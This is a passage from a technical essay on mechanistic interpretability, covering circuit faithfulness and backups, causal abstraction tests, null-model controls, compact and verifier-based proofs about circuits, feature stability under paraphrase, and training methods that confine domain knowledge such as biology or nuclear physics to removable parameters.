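All three circuits score perfectly on the first two rows, the only ones an ordinary faithfulness test covers. Ablating one route at a time reveals neither, because the other serves as a backup. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no preference for simplicity can break the tie because the two routes are mirror images.

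Forcing each route on distinguishes the candidate circuits, since only the circuit with both routes matches the full model in every row. A completeness test would also reveal the mistake, because the model still outputs "steam" without route A. But the correct circuit then fails the usual minimality test, because it still works when either route alone is removed. When a model has a true backup, we can't expect its circuit to be both complete and minimal.

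This example is easy because we know where the routes are. In a large model, a backup may work only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that would reveal it is an open problem.

### Testing a stated algorithm

A more demanding approach is to write down an algorithm first and then check whether the model's internal values behave like its steps. The theory behind this is causal abstraction. The German rule for switching to the severe accident guidelines, mentioned earlier, can be written as three steps:

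1. Overheated = the core has been above 336°C for more than 10 minutes.
2. High dose = the dose rate in part of the containment is above its limit.
3. Switch = overheated or high dose.

The hypothesis is that some part of the model holds the answer to step 1 of the algorithm. To test it, a researcher runs the model on one case while replacing that part's value with its value from another case. This is activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the result of every swap. All the cases below last 15 minutes.

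| Case being run | Case copied from | Prediction if the part holds "overheated" | Prediction if it holds the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320°C, low dose | 350°C, low dose | Switch | Switch |
| 350°C, high dose | 320°C, low dose | Switch | Don't switch |
| 320°C, low dose | 320°C, high dose | Don't switch | Switch |

The experiment in the first row is the obvious one, but it can't distinguish an intermediate step from the final decision, as the experiments in the other two rows can. The usual score, interchange-intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps for which the model gives the same answer as the algorithm.

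Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general condition:

τ(model after intervention *i*) = algorithm after intervention ω(*i*)

Here τ translates the model's internal values into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions on the model into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the model and then applying τ has to give the same values as running the algorithm under the intervention that ω produces.

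A step such as "overheated" may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map φ, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert back with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search trains φ to make the model's answers agree with the algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. No group of its neurons corresponded to the intermediate steps of checking whether each pair matches, but both steps could be found after rotating the coordinates of its activations.

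### Maps that fit anything

A map trained to pass the test may pass it even if the network doesn't use the proposed algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The main conditions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input and that every answer is reachable from every layer. The map can then recover the whole input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and select a hidden state that produces that answer.

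The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. They used the sentences about Mary, John and the gift, and an algorithm that first checks the order of the names. With a flexible map, Pythia models that still had their random starting weights scored 100%. Those models had not learned to track names, so the score must have come from the map.

The standard reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. Geiger and colleagues hold that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, and that this class should be chosen for how well it helps with generalisation and prediction. The experiments give this some support. Rotations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and the flexible map scored poorly when the test sentences used names that weren't in its training data. Testing on new names takes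 little effort, and I see no good reason to skip it.

Restricting the map isn't enough, however. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a rotation can combine two unrelated directions and make them look like one working part. Consider a hidden state with two coordinates. The first is 1 if the text mentions a German plant and −1 if it mentions a Finnish one, and no later layer uses it. The second decides the answer: positive values give "steam" and negative values give "electricity". For the low-pressure pump, the second coordinate is −0.4 in both countries.

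The Finnish sentence therefore has the state (−1, −0.4) and the German one has (1, −0.4). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the diagonal, along which both original coordinates rise equally, a single variable. Copying its value from the German sentence into the Finnish one adds 1 to each original coordinate, so the state becomes (0, 0.6) and the model answers "steam". The model never uses the country, but a researcher who looked only at such swaps would conclude that the country determines what drives the pump.

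Sutter, Yao and colleagues used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations to find such features in trained language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. In the pump example, changing each coordinate separately would expose the trick, because changing the country coordinate alone has no effect.

A genuine match between a network and an algorithm can also leave it unclear where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish this, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one network and one algorithm can have several valid maps between them.

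### Dead salmon and null models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the lesson to neural networks and separates four kinds of failure:

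| Failure | What goes wrong | How it could arise with the reactor model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests | Six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | No six units in one layer can account for the answers |
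| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Routes A and B each explain "steam" |
| Mismatch with the claim | The measurement is of something else | A fall in BLEU stands in for a loss of knowledge |

More data helps with the first failure but does nothing for the third, which needs new interventions or a narrower class of explanations.

To test an explanation against a null model, a researcher runs the whole analysis on a system that lacks the claimed mechanism and checks whether it still produces an explanation. The options include a network with random weights, a network with one block reset, activations under a random rotation, shuffled labels and a half-trained copy. The choice matters because each option tests something different.

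In one of the paper's experiments, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using BERT's activations. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

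A model with random weights would be too weak a control for a fine-tuned reactor model, because it lacks English as well as reactor knowledge. The original Gemma, or the copy tuned on railway signalling suggested earlier, would be a much better control.

### How known circuits fare

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

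- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. A circuit that nearly always beats the model fails.
- Independence: after the removal of the circuit, the remaining model's scores should bear no relation to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

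The tests covered six circuits from earlier work. Two came from transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuits were already known. The other four included the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, such as adding "ley" to "Durs" when "Dursley" appeared earlier, and the greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

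| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (Mary and John) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data gave no strong evidence against the circuit, which is more likely when the test set is small or noisy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these tests miss a real fault.

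Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. Despite the failures, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Yet the first circuit could lose about 20% of its edges, and the second about 50%, without becoming much less faithful.

With resampled values, removing either of these two circuits disturbed the model more than removing every edge in the model. A large effect from removing a circuit is therefore poor evidence by itself that the circuit is the right one.

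### A test for the six reactor units

Lee's six units never faced a comparison with random sets. Such a test is straightforward, assuming that the units are output coordinates, as seems likely:

1. Measure the typical size of each of the final layer's 1,152 output coordinates in the tuned model.
2. For each of the six, pick at random one of the 20 other coordinates closest to it in size, without repeats. This gives one matched set.
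3. Set those six coordinates to zero, put the same evaluation questions to the model, and record the drop in mean BLEU.
4. Do this for 1,000 sets, and count the number *k* whose drop is at least 0.011, the drop Lee found.

The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + 1,000)

The extra 1 on each line stands for Lee's own set and keeps *p* above zero. If no random set did as much damage, *p* would be 0.001. If 20 did, it would be 21/1,001, or 0.021. At the usual 5% threshold, the result is significant if *k* is 49 or less. The experimenter should use the unrounded drop, because 0.011 is the difference between two rounded averages and the true figure could be from 0.010 to 0.012.

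The evaluation set has about 260 questions, so the test needs about 260,000 short answers, which is manageable for a model this small. A first run with 20 random sets would need a fiftieth as many answers and could still reach *p* = 0.048 if none of the sets matched Lee's drop.

Matching by size matters because zeroing a large coordinate disturbs the model more. If the six coordinates are among the largest in the layer, even the closest matches may be much smaller. Zeroing the random sets would then do little damage, and the six would seem special only because they are large.

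A small *p*-value would show that these six units affect BLEU more than most sets of similar size, which would strengthen the claim of harm. It wouldn't show that the units hold facts, matter only for reactors or work together.

A statistically significant result also wouldn't show that the original set is unique. There are up to 20⁶, or 64 million, ways to choose a matched set. If 20 of the 1,000 sampled sets did at least as much damage as the original, then roughly 2% of all matched sets would too, which could be more than a million.

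A large *p*-value would remove the reason for singling out these six, but it wouldn't show that they are useless, because reactor knowledge might be spread so widely that many sets carry an equal share.

The test also doesn't check the rule Lee used to pick the six units. To check it, the experimenter could fine-tune more copies of Gemma on the same reactor answers, paired with the wrong questions. These copies would learn the style and vocabulary of the answers but not which answer belongs to which question. If the rule still selects mostly the same units, their change in activity depends little on knowing the right answer.

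### Useful without being unique

Some researchers doubt that explanations should have to be unique. On the pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely adopts, an explanation is a model of a model. It is good if it helps people predict or control the system, and several can be good at once. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms, without seeing this as a problem.

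The comparison with mechanics slightly understates the problem, because the two versions of mechanics agree on every prediction, whereas rival circuits may agree only on the tests that have been run. A circuit's usefulness should also be compared with a null model, since a random set of units might support the same predictions. The pragmatic view still gives a workable rule, which is to report all the explanations that survive and find out where they disagree.

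The disagreement matters for some tasks but not others. Someone who only wants to predict the answer for the high-pressure pump can use route A, route B or both. But if a plant replaced the steam turbine with an electric motor, an engineer who wanted the model to stop answering "steam" would need the one circuit that includes the backup. Disabling route A alone would change nothing, because the backup would still produce that answer.

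## What can be proved about a circuit

All the tests so far compare a circuit with its model on a sample of inputs. If the two agree on 300 randomly chosen questions, they probably disagree less than 1% of the time, because a circuit with a 1% failure rate would have a 95% chance of failing at least once. But this holds only for questions drawn in the same way, and it still allows rare failures. A proof covers every input in a stated set. Its value depends on which inputs are in the set and exactly what it guarantees about them.

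### Shorter proofs from better explanations

The simplest way to prove that a model is accurate is to run it on every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether an explanation of how a model works can replace most of that computation (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so checking them all is feasible. On average, the models got 99.92% of them right.

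The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the input is 10, 12, 3, 11, then 12 gets about 73% of the attention, 11 gets about 21% and 10 gets about 6%, so 12 gets the highest score.

This explanation shortens the proof in two ways. First, the head's output is a weighted average, so a model that is right on certain simple inputs must also be right on mixtures of them. For example, if it is right on [5, 5, 40, 12], [9, 9, 40, 12] and a few similar inputs, it must be right on [5, 9, 40, 12]. The researchers therefore only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Second, numbers far below the largest get very little attention, so the researchers treated them as one group and assumed the group always contained whichever number did the most harm.

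| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simple inputs only | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are the same in every row, but the guarantee falls because the shorter proofs have to allow for the worst case in whatever they don't check. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. They give the unexplained parts of the model the values that would do the most damage, rather than replacing them with zero or a mean.

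Pessimal ablation can expose a backup that ordinary tests miss. The imaginary model described earlier has two routes to "steam", A and B, which both switch on for the high-pressure pump. An analyst who knows only about route A can prove that the model answers "steam" on the high-pressure sentence, because A alone guarantees it. On the low-pressure sentence, the analyst has to assume that the unexplained route B might switch on and produce the wrong answer, so the proof guarantees a correct answer on only one of the two sentences. Explaining both routes extends the guarantee to both sentences.

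Gross and colleagues also found that the guarantee tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. But a low guarantee can also come from a poor proof. When they left out one technique for adding up errors, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies compact proofs to a disagreement about networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a shape. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recount in *Evaluating Explanations* that two teams had explained the same model in ways that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. The group-operation paper offers a new explanation, which produced shorter proofs of tighter bounds, and argues that neither earlier one fully explains the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider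 compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations because the method takes into account many of the qualities that philosophers of science look for. Jaburi also contributed to one of the proofs in Gross and colleagues' paper, so their judgment isn't entirely independent.

### Errors that pile up

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is the part of the computation that nobody can explain. In one version of the proof, Gross and colleagues simplified a path that contributes almost nothing to the output and put a crude bound on the remaining error. The guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%. A more careful bound on the same path brought it back to 63.3%.

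The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. This could remove the need to write each proof by hand. The error bound passes from layer to layer:

error after this layer ≤ *K* × (error after the previous layer) + new error

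Here *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose *K* is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01. After 26 layers, the number in Gemma 3 1B, the bound on the total error is about 671,000. The real error might be tiny because errors often cancel, but a proof can't rely on cancellation unless someone can show why it happens.

The method gives meaningful bounds for single MLP layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, but the bound for the whole model guarantees nothing. Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron, because the proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Training with a penalty on the other features raised that share to 80% but increased the reconstruction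 error by about 20%. Training future models and their replacements with proofs in mind may therefore make the proofs easier to write.

### Circuits that provably agree with the model

A circuit can also come with a proof that it agrees with the full model, whether or not the model is right. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) produced such proofs in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with a neural network verifier. A verifier is software that takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of a forbidden output. It either proves that no input in the set produces that output, finds one that does, or runs out of time. The set can be infinite, such as every image whose pixel values are all within 0.01 of those in a given image.

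Verifiers normally examine one network at a time. Hadad and colleagues joined the full model and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input, then used the verifier to check the difference between the two outputs. The shared input ensures that both outputs are compared on the same input. If the networks were checked separately and both scores ranged from 3 to 5 over the set, those ranges alone would allow a difference of 2, even if the scores were identical on every input.

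With the parts outside the circuit fixed at zero, the input guarantee is

|circuit(*z*) − model(*z*)| ≤ δ for every *z* within ε of the chosen examples

The search for a circuit starts with the full model and tries removing one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search but tested only the examples themselves, then used the verifier to check whether the resulting circuits met the guarantee.

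| Images | Parts in model | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that met the guarantee | Parts in certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Runways | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

The certified circuits all meet the guarantee by construction and are only slightly larger. Finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for a sampled circuit.

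The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the certified circuits. The sampled search used only three images per circuit, and it would probably have done better if it had also checked slightly altered copies of them. The digit test was also odd. It required the right digit's score to stay within 2 points of the model's but put no limit on the other digits' scores, so a circuit could pass and still choose the wrong digit. When the researchers instead required the right digit to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

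A wider guarantee also requires a larger circuit. When pixels could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average certified circuit for digits grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. The larger circuit is nearly the whole network, so it explains very little.

The patching guarantee deals with a problem from earlier, that a circuit's score depends on the values an experimenter gives to the rest of the model:

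|circuit(*x*, with the rest set to *a*) − model(*x*)| ≤ δ for every *a* that the rest can take on the stated inputs

Of the circuits found with zero or mean values, only 33–63% met this guarantee, depending on the task. The certified circuits were about the same size. Researchers no longer have to pick one replacement value, but they do have to pick the set of inputs the values come from.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

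Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. They use a toy network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six parts:

- *v*₁ = *x*₂
- *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁
- *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂
- *v*₆ = 0

The network outputs the XOR of all six parts, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of *x*₁ cancel out, and so do *v*₄ and *v*₅, so the output always equals *x*₂. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs *x*₂ for all four possible inputs.

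| Form | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | *v*₁ |

The full network is only quasi-minimal because *v*₆ does nothing. (Hadad and colleagues give the first five parts as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but removing any one of those breaks the circuit, so that set is also locally minimal.) The set *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ passes the test of removing one part at a time, but *v*₂ and *v*₃ are useless and can be removed together.

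Requiring subset-minimality still leaves competing explanations. The pair *v*₂ and *v*₄ recovers *x*₂ indirectly, by combining *x*₁ with *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and three other pairs do the same. These four pairs and *v*₁ alone give five circuits that are faithful on every input and have no removable parts. Choosing the smallest circuit selects *v*₁ here, but it does not decide between routes A and B.

Most searches remove parts one at a time, which can produce a circuit that is only locally minimal. Such a search is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network lacks this property, since *v*₁ is faithful but *v*₁ and *v*₂ together are not. Hadad and colleagues proved that the property holds when the researcher certifies the input and patching guarantees together, under two conditions. The patching inputs must include every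 input covered by the input guarantee, and any mixture of activations from two patching inputs must also occur on a single patching input.

The condition about mixtures is hard to meet. The pump model fails it because routes A and B always switch on together. The theorem therefore doesn't cover models with this kind of backup, where a guarantee of minimality would be most useful.

### Proving other things about a circuit

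A proof that a circuit agrees with the model doesn't show what the circuit does. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) comes closer by comparing a small circuit with a short symbolic program. A solver checks whether the two make the same decision on every input in a declared set, and whether each of the circuit's connections is necessary. For the German rule on switching to the severe accident guidelines, the program would be the rule itself, and the set would be every permitted combination of temperature, duration and dose rate. The method isn't meant for arbitrary language models. If a circuit is too hard to encode, the solver checks a symbolic stand-in, and the result depends on how well the stand-in matches the circuit.

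Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove something else, that a circuit would stay the same if a few of the examples used to find it had been different. They run the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples, keep the parts that nearly always appear, and leave out those that appear inconsistently. The number of examples that someone could add, remove or replace without changing the result is

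*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down

where *p* is the chance of leaving out each example and τ is how consistently a part has to appear. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. The method works on GPT-2 Small because it doesn't need a verifier. On the sentences about Mary and John, the stable circuit needed 58% fewer edges than an ordinary one to get every answer right.

An engineer could apply this to Lee's rule for choosing six units. With about 260 evaluation questions, *p* = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee would cover changes to any five questions, but each run would use only about 26 of the 260. A stable choice can still be a bad one, since a rule that always selects neurons for capitalised abbreviations would pass the stability test easily if every sample of reactor text is full of them.

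### Replacement models under paraphrase

None of these proofs covers the learned features that researchers use to interpret large language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied how stable such features are when a sentence is reworded. They tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five language models, including Gemma 3 1B, the size that Lee used. For one word in each sentence, they compared the 20 most active features before and after changing the text that precedes it. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

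| Change to the sentence | GPT-2 autoencoder | GPT-2 transcoder | Gemma 3 1B autoencoder | Gemma 3 1B transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Synonyms for all earlier content words | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Rewritten by a language model | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

For the Gemma transcoder, this means that about 16 of the 20 features survived a single synonym and about 11 survived a full rewrite.

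These figures are worst cases found by a search, and the worst case may not come from a real sentence. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations produced by its paraphrases, drew the smallest box that contained them all, and searched the box for the point with the lowest overlap. If two paraphrases give the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), which neither produces.

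The same caution applies to their most striking example, a request to explain how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the eight strongest features concerned biology, which might alert a safety auditor. The permitted changes included replacing "someone" with "somebody", and at the point the search found, all four biology features were no longer in the top eight. But the search was designed to remove them, and the point it found wasn't the activation that the "somebody" sentence produces.

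The researchers then used a verifier to bound the replacement's error at every point in the box:

|MLP(*h*) − transcoder(*h*)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every *h* in the box

For an autoencoder, they compared the reconstruction with the original activations. In GPT-2, they certified an error below 1 for the autoencoder at layer 1, but the bounds grew much larger in later layers. The largest errors they found by direct search also grew, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase.

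Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, with a penalty on its worst error over the box, tightened the certified bound by about 90%. It also cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14 and somewhat reduced the autoencoder's accuracy on the original sentences. The typical certified bound was still about 50, while the boxes typically extended only about 0.7 from their centre in any coordinate. This bound is therefore still far larger than the changes caused by paraphrasing.

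The features improved less. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could ever match its lowest value in the box. Suppose a feature's value ranges from 5 to 7, and 25 other features could reach 5 or more. The feature might always stay in the top 20, but the verifier can't prove that it will. Even after retraining, only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 features were certain to remain.

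Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 rather than the autoencoder. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed on 21% of the paraphrases that swapped in a single synonym. If the model computes something different, a faithful replacement should show different features. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could measure overlap only on real paraphrases that leave the model's prediction unchanged. Low overlap on those paraphrases would be much better evidence against the features.

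Ladner and Althoff's certificates also cover one layer at a time. They built each layer's box from a sample of paraphrases, so a new paraphrase could land outside it. A proof for the whole model would have to start from the text and show that everything leaving one block falls inside the box for the next. Ladner and Althoff describe this as a vision for future work, and estimate that their boxes at layer 6 of GPT-2 are about five times too small for it.

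### From certified agreement to expert knowledge

These methods are far from certifying what a language model knows about reactors. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and certified circuits work only on small models so far, and certify behaviour without identifying a unique true circuit. Hadad and colleagues allowed the verifier up to 45 seconds per check on their digit network, which has 31 neurons. Gemma 3 1B has 179,712 MLP neurons, so trying to remove each one once would take about three months at that rate, and checks on a network of that size would almost certainly take longer than 45 seconds.

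Even with faster verifiers, it would still be hard to define the set of inputs that share a question's meaning. Changing every pixel slightly almost never turns a 3 into an 8, so a small box around an image is a reasonable stand-in for "the same digit". In text, changing "high-pressure" to "low-pressure" reverses the answer about the pump, while a complete rewording may leave it the same. A box large enough to contain every rewording that preserves the answer could easily contain some that change it.

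Lists of synonyms don't fix this. WordNet, the dictionary that Ladner and Althoff used, gives "heart" and "ticker" as synonyms for one sense of "pump". A list can also omit a format that matters. For the model trained on invented capitals, a proof covering only full sentences could have been correct and still missed the failure on list items.

Proving that a circuit agrees with the model also doesn't show that the model's answers are right. A circuit certified to agree with Lee's tuned model would have to reproduce its errors, such as the apparently invented "Swedish Defense Equipment". That would help an engineer trace an error to its source. Gross and colleagues could prove accuracy because a simple formula gives the correct answer to their task, finding the largest of four numbers. For reactor questions, experts have to write the answer key, so a proof of accuracy can only be as good as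 their answers.

Testing a model on every prompt in a fixed list proves how it behaves on that list, and this is already practical. An engineer could combine 2 pumps, 50 wordings and 100 plant conditions into 10,000 questions, run Lee's model on all of them with randomness switched off, and check every answer. The proof would cover only those questions in that exact software setup, and it would not require finding a circuit. A circuit would help only if it let the engineer extend the guarantee to untested questions, as the explanation of the attention head did for the task of finding the largest of four numbers.

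## How training places domain knowledge and moves it

Every method described so far searches a finished model. A developer who controls the training can instead decide in advance which parameters may learn about a field, so no search is needed. Fine-tuning a model after someone has analysed it may change which parts it uses for that field, so the analysis may no longer apply.

### Choosing which parameters learn from a text

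Training compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Suppose that, for a sentence about cell division, the calculation is to raise parameter A by 0.02 and parameter B by 0.03. Ordinary training makes both changes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed cancelling some of these changes depending on the text. If the developer has reserved B for biology, training on this sentence changes only B, although the model still uses both parameters to make its prediction.

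They tried this on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Twenty tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", could update only 80 MLP dimensions in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those dimensions at first hurt the model slightly more on ordinary web text than on text about dangerous biology. They then repaired the model with a little training on web text and gave it two biology passages to relearn from. Its loss was still 0.18 above the original model's on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The gap was almost as large when they left the 20 tokens out of the score, so the deleted dimensions had held more than those words.

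Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for biology. They then trained it on English Wikipedia, treating three kinds of article differently:

| Article | Parameters used to predict | Parameters changed |
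|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved ones only |
| Labelled as not biology | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The training described in the second row makes the rest of the model work without the reserved parameters. After training, the researchers set those parameters to zero, which should remove biology and leave everything else intact.

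### What the model loses

Shilov and colleagues compared their method with the obvious alternative, filtering the training data. A weak filter left out the biology articles, and a strict one also left out those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38% less training.

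| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak or strict filter | 95–96% | 7% (weak), 67% (strict) | −10% (weak), −15% (strict) |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary one on other subjects because the saved training time went to those subjects. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but it made the model considerably worse at medicine and chemistry. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since even the weak filter made the model worse at related subjects.

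A model can hold knowledge it has stopped using, so a high loss doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The researchers retrained each model on biology and counted how many tokens it needed to catch up with an ordinary model. A model that had gone through a standard unlearning method after its original training needed 13 million tokens, while the masked model and the strictly filtered one each needed 92 million. This slow relearning is much better evidence of removal than a high loss, because a little training should have restored any biology that survived elsewhere in another form.

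However, the masked model was bad at biology even before the removal, with a penalty of 85%, so the reserved parameters had learned little that could be removed. The method worked well for preventing knowledge, but this version is weak evidence that a knowledgeable model's biology can be stored in a known place. A looser version, which reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles also change the token vectors and the MLP output projections, gives better evidence. Its biology penalty rose from 30% before removal to 88% after, so the reserved parts accounted for much of its knowledge, but the relearning test used the stricter version.

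### Texts with missing labels

Labels for a whole training set will contain mistakes. To measure their effect, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish. If they had filtered the training data instead and missed the same stories, the model would have learned from all of them.

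Cloud and colleagues call the likely cause absorption. Once the reserved parameters begin to handle Spanish, they also help predict unlabelled Spanish, so they receive most of the updates from that text. In another model, they reserved one coordinate of the residual stream for the word "California". The coordinate also came to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although nobody had assigned those words to it.

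In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on fields closer to reactor engineering. They added four small modules to every MLP block of an 800-million-parameter model, one each for nuclear physics, virology, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp. Text from each field always updated that field's module, but updated the shared parameters only half the time. Raising a module's strength from zero to one gradually restored performance in its field to the level of an ordinary model and left general performance unchanged.

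With half the labels missing, the model without a field's module predicted that field's text as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for data filtering. So absorption helped here too, but the figure would have to be much lower than 60% to call the field absent. Some of the remaining ability is probably general English, which helps with any document. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, so the module for nuclear physics may hold the field's vocabulary and style as well as its facts.

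### Readable but not separable

Spanish is an easy test case because it shares few words with English. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) asked whether ordinary training separates subjects as well as it separates languages. As in the entropy method, they calculated what share of each MLP neuron's total activity fell in each of four domains, using three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A neuron equally active in all four domains would have a share of 25% in each. About 1% of neurons had a share above 60% in one domain when the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and code. None of the 939,008 neurons did when the domains were quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and elementary science, yet a probe could tell these subjects apart with more than 85% accuracy.

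The two results are compatible. Suppose each of 100 neurons has an average activation of 1.1 on reactor questions and 1.0 on aviation questions, with independent random variation of about 0.3. One neuron's activation is enough to identify the subject 57% of the time, barely above chance. The sum of all 100 is enough 95% of the time, because the small differences add up and the random variation partly cancels. The subject is therefore easy to read from all the neurons together, even though there is no separate group of reactor neurons to remove.

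Armstrong and colleagues then switched off the 2% of neurons with the strongest preference for each domain, and subtracted the damage from switching off random neurons. For languages and code, the average loss in the chosen domain rose by 1.8 to 3.4, which makes the right token 6 to 29 times less likely, while the other domains hardly changed. For subjects, accuracy fell by 12 to 18 percentage points on the chosen subject and by 3 to 8 on the others. The researchers call this pattern flat, which seems too strong because the chosen subject lost more accuracy than the others. Still, this method couldn't remove one subject without harming the rest.

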